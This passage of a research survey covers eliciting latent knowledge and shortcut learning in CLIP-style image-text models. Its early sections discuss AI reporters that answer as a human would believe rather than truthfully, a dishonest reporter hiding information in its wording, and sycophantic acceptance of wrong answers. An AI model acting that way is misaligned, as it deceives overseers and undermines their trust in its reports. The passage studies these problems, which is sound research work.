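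Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within such a margin. The loss could penalise only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary choices between acceptable answers no longer count. An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, and the person could then decline to answer. A reporter trained on only 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Designers could also look for the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues consider bad data the more tractable problem, and devote most of their report to choosing between reporters that fit the data equally well.

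### Attempts to favour the translator

One proposal is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to model how people reason about the world, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, defining "the diamond is in the room" could take more bits than modelling a person. Penalising computation time has a similar problem.

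Another check is to compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, that looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to give answers that are consistent by any test people can apply. They don't consider this reply conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent might take more computation than answering truthfully.

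The Alignment Research Center, which made this argument, invited further proposals in early 2022 and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. One proposal requires the reporter's answers to change gradually as the world changes. For example, a robber might raise a fake screen in front of the camera faster and faster over repeated attempts, until the movement falls between two frames. A translator's answers would barely change from one attempt to the next, while a simulator's would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's internal state very little but reverses the meaning, so even a translator's answers would jump.

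Another family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers help a second AI system with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, but a dishonest reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of wording. The center awarded 32 prizes, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it has any plausible counterexample, because they want one that would still work for systems much more capable than people. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. These counterexamples don't establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Training may never find a rule with a lower loss, and networks often rely on an easily extracted feature rather than a more predictive one. If capable systems tend to form the same concepts as people, as the natural abstraction argument holds, the dictionary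 might be short. So the practical question is whether the truth is easier to find inside a trained model than a prediction of human opinion is.

### Finding the truth inside a model trained on mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrong ones when "Bob" did. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. Bob's mistakes followed rules. On addition problems, Bob accepted a result only if its first digit was one too high. When judging whether one sentence contradicted another, Bob looked for words such as "not" and "never".

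They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's answers and tested them on Bob's prompts. The probes mostly predicted the correct answers, even where the model's output repeated Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%.

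This is good evidence that a model can learn a labeller's mistakes without losing the concept, even when the mistakes don't depend on the truth. Bob's rule about negation words ignores the truth, and the best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions. It recovered 81% for his addition rule, which requires the model to compute the correct sum. The main limitation is that half of the training taught each model to give Alice's correct answers. In the vault, nobody can provide correct answers about undetectable tampering, so training might do less to make the reporter use what the predictor represents.

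Other researchers try to avoid human mistakes by not using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another. On a set of maths problems and a test of common misconceptions, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as training on the true answers. But the most coherent set of labels may reflect something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of related methods on political statements. When models were prompted to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

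### Telling the model about the bias

Harris and colleagues instead describe the evaluator's bias in the training prompt, so the model can learn to link the biased behaviour to that description. When the model is used, the prompt describes an unbiased evaluator.

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Before this training, a second model rated 82.0% of the Llama model's responses to paired political questions as even-handed. Ordinary training on the slanted texts reduced this to 49.8%. When each training prompt correctly described the text's viewpoint and the test prompt asked for an unbiased one, the figure was 64.8%, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. When the descriptions were shuffled, the figure was 49.4%.

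In the second experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. In the middle of that range, accepting a wrong answer scored about as well as rejecting it. When trained without descriptions of the evaluator, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, about the same as before training. When the training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompt described one that was not suggestible at all, the rate fell to 21.6%. The model learned to respond strongly to the description in six of the nine training runs but stayed sycophantic in the other three.

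Shuffled descriptions didn't help in either experiment, so the method depends on accurate information about the bias. Harris and colleagues could describe the bias exactly because they had created it, but designers who don't know that their labellers share a mistake can't describe it to the model.

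## How missing and wrong caption details shape what contrastive models learn

In a dataset with class labels, every example is labelled for the concept the designers care about, though the label is sometimes wrong. A web caption may name one object in a photograph, get its colour wrong and leave out everything else. OpenAI's CLIP learned to recognise pictures from captions like these, without class labels. It used contrastive learning, which makes the representations of an image and its caption more similar and those of mismatched images and captions less similar. Two theories of contrastive learning predict what a model learns from incomplete or faulty captions. Their predictions are the same for the intended concept but differ for shortcuts.

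### One training step

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. A photograph and a caption are similar when their two lists point in nearly the same direction. A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of K photographs with their captions and encode them all.
2. Compute the similarity of every photograph with every caption. The results fill a table with K rows and K columns, and the matching pairs lie on the diagonal.
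3. For each photograph, turn its row of similarities into probabilities. The loss is small if the matching caption gets most of the probability.
4. Do the same for each caption, using its column.
5. Average the 2K losses and adjust both encoders to reduce the result.

If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of photograph i and caption j, the loss for photograph i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar caption.

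Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a brown cow on a beach. The photograph's similarity is 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with "a black cow in a meadow" and 0.10 with "a dog on a sofa" (invented figures). With τ = 0.05, the three captions get probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Training pushes each wrong similarity down in proportion to its probability, so the black cow's caption is pushed down about 20 times as hard as the dog's. The contrastive model therefore has to distinguish two cows that a classifier trained on labels would treat as the same answer.

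After training, the model can classify pictures without further examples. A user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the model picks the prompt most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

### Telling two cows apart

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) show how this can weaken a shortcut. To get an exact solution, they use linear encoders and a simpler loss, which is the average similarity of mismatched pairs minus that of matching pairs, plus a penalty on large weights.

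Take one feature of the photograph and one feature of the caption, and let w be the weight on their product in the similarity score. This weight lowers the loss by w × C, where C is the covariance of the two features across the training pairs (how strongly they rise and fall together). It also adds a penalty of ρw²/2, where ρ sets the penalty's strength. The total is lowest at w = C/ρ, so up to a constant,

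similarity ≈ Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (image feature i) × (caption feature j)

The table of all the Cᵢⱼ is called the cross-covariance matrix. In *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) proved that with linear encoders and a family of losses that includes CLIP's, each training step amounts to factorising a similar matrix.

In the first example that Xue and colleagues analyse, the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 otherwise. The core feature is y plus random variation with variance σ², which stands for how differently cows look. The shortcut, grass, stays close to +1 or −1. It matches the label with probability p in training but only half the time in testing. If captions describe both features in full, the covariances are:

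| | Core feature in caption | Grass in caption |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature in image | 1 + σ² | 2p − 1 |
| Grass in image | 2p − 1 | about 1 |

The prompt "a photo of a cow" names the core feature and no particular background, so only the first column affects a picture's score:

score = (1 + σ²) × core + (2p − 1) × grass

With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and grass a weight of 1. The model answers correctly when a cow picture's score is positive. For a cow on a beach, the score averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive about 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, it averages 3 and is positive about 93% of the time. Half the test pictures are conflict cases, so overall accuracy is about 81%, the lower bound Xue and colleagues prove for large datasets. No model can exceed 85%, because cows vary so much in this example that some look like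 non-cows.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. By the same formula, adding a description of grass to the prompt would give weights of 3 and 2 and lower accuracy on beach cows to about 63%.

Supervised learning on the same data reaches an accuracy of at most 2/3 overall and 1/3 on conflict cases. This bound comes from work by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues on overparameterized models, and it applies when the core feature varies much more than the shortcut. The classifier then gives grass at least 1.5 times as much weight as the cow. Variation among cows is noise for the classifier because it makes the core feature a less reliable guide to the label, but it helps a contrastive model find the matching photograph because the caption repeats it. On test pictures that resemble the training data, though, the classifier is more accurate, at 99.4% against about 93%, so ordinary testing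 would favour the model that relies on grass.

The contrastive result doesn't depend on conflict cases. If every training cow stood on grass (p = 1), the model would still classify 69% of beach cows correctly. The grass rule would fit all the class labels in such data, but it can't help match captions such as "brown cow" and "black cow" to the right photographs.

### Captions that only name the class

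This advantage disappears if captions only name the class. The core feature's weight in the formula falls from 1 + σ² to 1, the same as the weight of grass, and the model does no better than chance on beach cows. How precisely captions describe the grass makes no difference, because the score for "cow" doesn't use that column of the table.

A result about the text encoder in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, by Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), helps to explain this. They study captions that name a thing at any level of generality, so a picture of a labrador may come with "labrador", "dog" or "animal". They keep the image representations fixed and train only the text encoder. Each word's representation moves towards the average representation of the images it captions, so "dog" ends up near the middle of the labradors, corgis and other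 dogs. Similarly, "cow" would move towards the average cow photograph, which contains a lot of grass. Words that never appear in a caption all end up with the same representation.

Contrasting pictures of the same class therefore helps only when their captions differ in a relevant way. If two pictures are both captioned "a cow", training pushes each one away from the other's caption, even though that caption fits. *FFF* (2024) treats such cases as errors in the training data. Its method looks for pairs that were treated as mismatches but do fit, counts them as matches, and trains with several captions per picture.

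### Bare trees in pictures of wolves

Captions can also separate a concept from its shortcut by mentioning the concept in pictures that are mainly of something else. Most photographs of trees show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. A caption that mentions the tree, unlike the label "wolf", is evidence that trees needn't be green.

Xue and colleagues model this with m pairs of classes. Each pair has its own core feature and a shortcut α times as strong, which always matches the class in training but is random in testing. Both features also appear in all other classes at a fraction β of their usual strength, where they vary independently. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised learning reaches at most 60% accuracy in testing.

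Contrastive learning reaches 100% if β²m is large enough. For these values, this condition requires more than 1,792 pairs of classes, but only more than 64 if the shortcut is just twice as strong as the core feature. So when the shortcut is strong, the core feature must appear in a very wide range of other pictures.

The captions also have to mention those background features often enough, which means about half the time when α = 10 and there are 3,600 pairs of classes. Accuracy is 100% above this threshold and at most 50% below it. The accuracy of real models is unlikely to change so abruptly, since the theoretical model has no noise and only a few possible values for each feature.

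### Experiments with full and reduced captions

Xue and colleagues tested the first mechanism on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, using small nonlinear networks for the images. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue, and the rest had a shade of red. The colours were reversed for the high digits. In testing, the colours were random. The "captions" were short lists of numbers that gave either the exact digit or only its group, and either the exact shade or only "blue" or "red".

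When captions usually gave the exact digit, the contrastive model did better than a supervised one on the randomly coloured test images. Its accuracy fell sharply when captions more often gave only the group. Giving the exact shade made little difference. These results agree with the theory, as does the supervised model's higher accuracy on images coloured as in training.

The evidence from real photographs is less direct. Xue and colleagues trained models on two collections of captioned images and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, including one made of sketches. They measured robustness by comparing accuracy on the altered images with accuracy on ordinary ones. The contrastive models were more robust than the supervised ones, and replacing the captions with class labels made them less robust. But the contrastive models were also less accurate on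 ordinary images, so the two kinds of model had roughly similar accuracy on the altered ones.

In these runs, only a small network on top of each encoder was trainable. The encoders came from CLIP, even in the supervised runs, so they had already learned from rich captions. The experiment therefore tests how the last few layers use existing features, and doesn't establish whether captions produced those features.

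A further experiment trained the encoders from scratch and removed same-class pairs from the comparison, so the model no longer had to distinguish one cow from another. Robustness fell, which it hadn't done when only the small networks were trainable. This is better evidence that contrasting within a class matters.

### Details that captions omit or get wrong

Xue and colleagues allow captions to omit details but assume that the details they include are correct. Web data often violates this assumption. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips didn't match their captions. Its theory covers both selection bias, where captions omit some attributes, and perturbation bias, where captions sometimes replace an attribute with a wrong value.

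Their example has three attributes: shape, size and colour. A photograph of a large black cat has the caption "A cat that is red color". Captions in this dataset always get shape right, always omit size and sometimes get colour wrong.

Cai and colleagues ask which image and text encoders would be best under an objective with two parts:

(average distance between matching representations) − ½ × (entropy of the image representations + entropy of the text representations)

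The first part is zero when every photograph has exactly the same representation as its caption. Entropy measures how widely and evenly the representations spread out, so the second part penalises encoders that give everything the same representation. The best encoders treat each attribute differently:

- Size: a large black cat and a small one can get the same caption. If the image encoder responded to size, at least one of the two photographs would have a different representation from its caption. The encoder must ignore size.
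- Colour: the same photograph might come with "black" or "red". It has only one representation, so the text encoder must give both captions that representation, which means ignoring the colour word. The image encoder then has to ignore colour as well.
- Shape: every caption gets it right, so the encoders can agree on it. Ignoring it would lower the entropy.

The best representation therefore depends only on shape. More data of the same kind doesn't change this, because the new captions have the same gaps and errors.

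In this theorem, any chance of error excludes an attribute completely. A colour word that is wrong once in a thousand captions has the same effect as one that is wrong nine times in ten. In the linear theory, by contrast, replacing 1% of the colour words at random would reduce the relevant covariance by only 1%. The experiments don't settle which account is more realistic for rare mistakes, because Cai and colleagues altered attributes with a probability of 75% or 90%.

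The theorem also fixes the length of the representation at the number of attributes that captions state reliably, a number that designers of real models don't know.

### What a model can still infer

A model that ignores an attribute may still carry information about it. Cai and colleagues simulated data with ten attributes. Captions omitted two of them, randomly altered another two and gave the remaining six correctly. The researchers then trained a small network to recover each attribute from the image representation. They measured success by R², the share of the attribute's variation that the network could predict:

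| Attributes | R² if attributes are independent | R² if attributes are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sometimes altered | 0.00–0.01 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Omitted | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The results closely matched the theorem when the attributes were independent. When they were correlated, the network could recover much of what the captions had omitted or altered, because the attributes the captions described correctly helped to predict the others. Even if every mention of grass were removed from a set of captions, grass would therefore still be predictable from the presence of a cow, but the removal could stop the model from using grass to identify cows.

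The conference version of *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* claimed that the learned representations "capture exactly" the information about the unaffected attributes. A revision from October 2026 narrows this claim. The theorem covers the objective above, whose best solutions may differ from those of CLIP's own loss. It also guarantees only local recovery, which means the encoder distinguishes slightly different shapes but might give two very different ones the same representation. Cai and colleagues construct an encoder that does this and still gets a perfect score.

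### Leaving out the grass

Both theories imply that captions should describe how the core feature varies. In Xue and colleagues' theory, those details lead the model to give the cow more weight than the grass. In Cai and colleagues' theory, a model can't learn to represent breed or pose unless captions state them reliably. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) supports this with an experiment that varied how many attributes the captions stated but used the same images. With fuller captions, models were less biased towards objects over their attributes and more accurate on downstream tasks.

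The two theories differ on whether leaving a nuisance such as grass out of captions helps. In the theory of Cai and colleagues, an encoder stops using grass once captions omit it, since a cow on a beach would otherwise fail to match its caption. In the linear theory, the omission has no effect on the score for "cow", because that score depends on how often grass in the picture occurs with "cow" in the caption, which stays the same if nobody writes "grass".

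The theories disagree because they define success differently. In one, every photograph must match its caption exactly, so even rare photographs of cows on beaches rule out any use of grass. In the other, photographs only have to match their captions well on average, so a few mismatches have little effect and grass keeps most of its weight. Real training probably falls in between. It never reaches a perfect match, but nonlinear encoders can represent a cow well enough to get much closer to one than linear encoders can.

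Cai and colleagues have evidence that omitting details from captions can help. In one simulation, the correct answer depended on five attributes, and two others were distorted in the test data. Models classified the distorted data better when suitably chosen attributes had been missing or unreliable in their training captions.

*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021), an earlier paper on images alone, found something similar in models that match two altered copies of the same picture. It proves that a simple network learns mostly noise if the copies are left unaltered, but learns the useful features if random masking makes the noise differ between them. In the paper's experiments, cropping alone left many colour features in the network, and randomly changing the colours removed them.

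Random recolouring, however, is a stronger intervention than a missing word because it breaks the link between the colours of the two copies in every pair. When a caption omits grass, the photograph still shows grass and the caption still contains "cow", so grass remains linked to the word. Omitting a nuisance is therefore most likely to help when the nuisance often varies separately from the concept. In both theories, it is harmful to omit how the concept itself varies.

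### How well the assumptions fit web data

To rule out a nuisance, Cai and colleagues assume that every combination of attributes has a positive probability density, meaning that none is impossible. Web photographs may barely satisfy this assumption, if at all. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes pairings of objects and backgrounds, such as zebras in grassland and sharks in water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in image-text models. If one shark photograph in 100,000 showed no water, the assumption would hold, but an encoder that used water to recognise sharks would fail to match only that one caption. If every shark photograph showed water, the theorem wouldn't rule out such an encoder.

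The linear theory works better here because its guarantee for the cow example holds even when the correlation is perfect. But the theory requires captions that distinguish one shark from another, and many web captions don't.

Its weak point is the linear encoder, which can only add up features with fixed weights. Theories of nonlinear encoders are starting to appear. *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* analyses two nonlinear encoders that train together and finds that misaligned pairs produce representations that mix several features. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* extends the analysis to Transformer-based encoders and finds that rare features make it harder to separate real features from noise. Both results suggest that a model may not isolate a core feature as cleanly as the simpler theories predict. In practice, *From What to How* (2025)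 finds CLIP models more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous prompts and with writing inside images.

Cai and colleagues also assume that captions always omit the same attributes, but only some web captions of cows mention their colour. The linear theory suggests that an attribute mentioned in half the captions would get a reduced weight, but the exact-matching theory doesn't yet cover such cases.

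Captions almost never mention some attributes. Cai and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. Each colour was named in 2.16% of captions on average and each everyday object in 1.63%, but each photo-editing effect, such as sepia, in only 0.0118%. Two models trained on this dataset were better at recognising animals and objects than emotions, which captions seldom mention. Emotions are also harder to see and to define than animals, so their rarity in captions may explain only part of the difference.

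## Shortcuts in image-text models trained on web data

Web captions omit and misstate a lot, yet CLIP's first results looked like a success for loose supervision. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, after training it on 400 million images paired with text from the web. One CLIP model and an older network trained on ImageNet's class labels both correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test images. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%. On photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%.

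### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary test pictures usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. To allow for this, researchers measure how far a model exceeds the accuracy they would expect from its ordinary score. They call the excess effective robustness:

effective robustness = A₂ − β(A₁)

A₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet's own test set, and A₂ is its accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The function β, a curve fitted to the scores of many ImageNet-trained models, predicts such a model's A₂ from its A₁. For example, on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score 69% on ImageNetV2, where the curve predicts 63%, so its effective robustness is 6 points.

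OpenAI's announcement of CLIP reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones. When OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets didn't improve. The classifier evidently learned something specific to ImageNet, which could be a set of shortcuts or just the way ImageNet defines its classes.

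### Varied pictures or informative captions

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five ways in which CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions, the written prompts at test time and the contrastive loss.

To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, researchers retrieved the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text using CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the photographs and their class labels. Both networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the first network with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised its accuracy but not its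 effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then trained a model on 15 million Flickr pictures using almost no language. They first trained an image encoder to match altered copies of the same picture, without any text, and then fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the captions.

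The other three candidates explained little. Earlier studies found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced almost no effective robustness. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. On this view, captions help indirectly, by removing the need to sort a varied web collection into classes by hand.

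The first experiment is a clean comparison of captions with labels, but the captions were poor. For example, a picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and a rambling description of well over a hundred words. The network trained on the full Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on captions that just named the class reached 50.5%. So the result doesn't rule out a benefit from captions that accurately describe how members of a class differ. The second experiment replaced one whole collection of pictures with another. It gives good reason to attribute the effect to the pictures, but the two collections differ in more than diversity.

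CLIP's performance depends partly on whether its training data included pictures like those in the tests. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, which people read with 99.75% accuracy, and OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to pictures unlike the training data. But similar training pictures don't fully explain CLIP's robustness. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that removed such pictures from the training data and still found strong robustness.

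### Evidence in favour of captions

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, compared contrastive models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from scanning captions for class names. The contrastive models were always more robust on the Flickr collection, but the classifiers were sometimes more robust on two other web collections. Because both methods used the captions, the comparison can't show whether captions are better than no captions. It does show that the training method can matter even when the pictures are the same, a possibility that Fang and colleagues' conclusion largely excludes. Feuer and colleagues also found that trends among weak models may not hold among accurate ones when the loss changes, which is a reason for caution about Fang and colleagues' 31.5% network.

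They also describe work by Santurkar and colleagues that gives more direct evidence that captions help. Contrastive training on captions produced better features for new tasks than training on pictures alone, provided there was enough data and the captions were descriptive and consistent. But this result is about learning a new task from the features, which is different from handling unfamiliar pictures without further training.

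Web collections contain far more pictures of some classes than of others, and a model can learn to favour the common ones. Wen and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between a class's frequency in training and the model's accuracy on it. Using the same Flickr text as Fang and colleagues, they found that this correlation fell and overall accuracy rose as they combined more of the titles, tags and descriptions.

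Longer text also names the class more often, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy. Titles alone contain the class name for 52% of the pictures, and all three kinds of text together for 94%. But captions that always named the class and gave no other details left about as strong a correlation as the least descriptive Flickr text, so the extra detail probably helped too.

Part of CLIP's advantage came from its training batches. A batch of 1,024 pictures covers only about 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so common classes are often absent when the model learns about a rare one. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each training step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on class names. None of these experiments measured reliance on backgrounds.

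### Polar bears on grass

Most of the tests on which CLIP did well grew out of the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. One of them, ImageNet-A, consists of pictures that a particular ImageNet-trained network gets wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead:

1. They collected 300–800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
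2. They removed unclear or mislabelled photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, water and grass.
3. They measured a small CLIP model's accuracy on each background and kept the animals for which it varied by more than 5%.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The test contains 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The small CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

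Other models also did worse on the hard group. In the table, B, L and bigG are increasing sizes of the same type of network, and LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B are web collections. DataComp-1B was filtered much more strictly than the other two.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
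| CLIP L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger models had smaller drops. More data of the same kind barely helped, as the pessimists about loose supervision would expect. CLIP B/16 dropped 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, which is five times as large.

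On hard photographs, ImageNet-trained models did better than CLIP models with similar accuracy on easy ones. OpenAI's L/14 model scored 85.4% on easy photographs and 70.3% on hard ones, where the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored nearly five points higher. When CLIP was trained on DataComp-1B, the difference from a comparable ImageNet-trained model was under two points.

This comparison favours the ImageNet-trained models, because the hard photographs were chosen based on a CLIP model's mistakes, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias. Neither test can show which kind of training produces more robust models in general, but together they suggest that models learn different shortcuts from each kind.

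Wang and colleagues also analysed the linear model in which CLIP-style training got 69% of beach cows right. Their theorem implies that if the grass signal is 1.5 times as strong as the cow signal, the model gets at least about half the beach cows wrong. They then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures whose background colour matched the object's class 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own training method was no more robust to new colours than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the captions never described how objects of the same class differ, so the linear theory wouldn't predict an advantage.

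### How much of the drop comes from the background

A vulture in a tree is usually perched, while one against the sky is usually flying, so CounterAnimal's groups can differ in pose and size as well as background. *Concept Regions Matter* points out a similar problem with its flamingos.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this directly by cropping each photograph to the animal and replacing the background with plain grey. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it had a cause other than the background. On Waterbirds, the same treatment raised this model's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%, so most of its errors there depended on the background.

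*Concept Regions Matter* gives a lower estimate of the background's influence on CounterAnimal. Its method hides parts of a picture from CLIP to find which ones support the model's answer. By this measure, the background drove only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This probably undercounts the background's influence, because when CLIP relies mainly on the animal, the method counts the error as a confusion between similar animals, even if grass in the background made the difference between "jaguar" and "cheetah".

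The same researchers used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each. A mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editor may also have altered the objects, so the background may not account for the whole drop. Shrinking the objects roughly doubled the share of errors that came from the background for most of the 18 CLIP and related models they tested.

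Systems that combine an image encoder with a large language model also use shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5, given 20 possible answers, scored 40.1% on the easy group of CounterAnimal and 30.1% on the hard one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such systems on 124 misleading patterns from real pictures, and even the best systems of the time often followed them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that weren't in the examples, but lowered overall performance.

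### Filtering the data and rewriting the captions

The CounterAnimal results suggest that filtering web data reduces reliance on backgrounds. For CLIP L/14, replacing LAION-2B with DataComp-1B cut the accuracy drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points, even though DataComp-1B is smaller.

*Concept Regions Matter* concludes that curated data reduces background reliance, but its results on edited pictures are mixed. Among L/14 models, the background caused 15.7% of errors after training on DataComp-1B and 16.9% after LAION-2B. For the smaller B/32 models, the share was 23.6% with DataComp-1B and 14.0% with OpenAI's original data. Filtering can remove captions that don't match their pictures, but a correctly captioned picture of a polar bear in the snow passes the filter and still lets a model learn to recognize the bear by the snow.

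Filtering can also change how much a model learns from a fixed number of pictures. Feuer and colleagues trained a contrastive model on two million random Flickr pictures, and it averaged 5.4% accuracy on unfamiliar test sets. A model trained on 2.2 million pictures whose captions matched a class name averaged 10.8%. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 11.9% to 16.7%, so only part of the gain is extra robustness.

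Another option is recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for web pictures. Feuer and colleagues assembled data with several kinds of captions, including some written by the captioning model BLIP, and concluded that better captions can improve robustness. A machine-written caption can mention the breed and pose of a cow in a picture that a person captioned "Our week in the Alps". But captioning models also make systematic errors. A model that learned from web data to expect grass under cows could repeat that mistake across millions of new captions.

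### Spider-Man and the word "spider"

A model with a holistic concept of Spider-Man should recognise the character in a photograph, in a drawing or by name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe single units in CLIP that come close to this. One responds to Spider-Man in costume or illustrated, to a picture of a spider and to an image of the written word "spider". OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, compares this unit to a human neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name.

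These units also make CLIP easy to fool. One that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it. Handwritten words in a photograph often fool the model too. Either the object or the text is enough to activate the unit, so it passes a test that removes one of them, but the model fails when the text contradicts the object.

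The training task probably encourages models to rely on text that appears in pictures. When a web picture shows a shop sign or a book cover, the caption often repeats its words, so reading them helps the model match the picture to its caption. Relying on this text can mislead the model when it has to name the object the text is written on.

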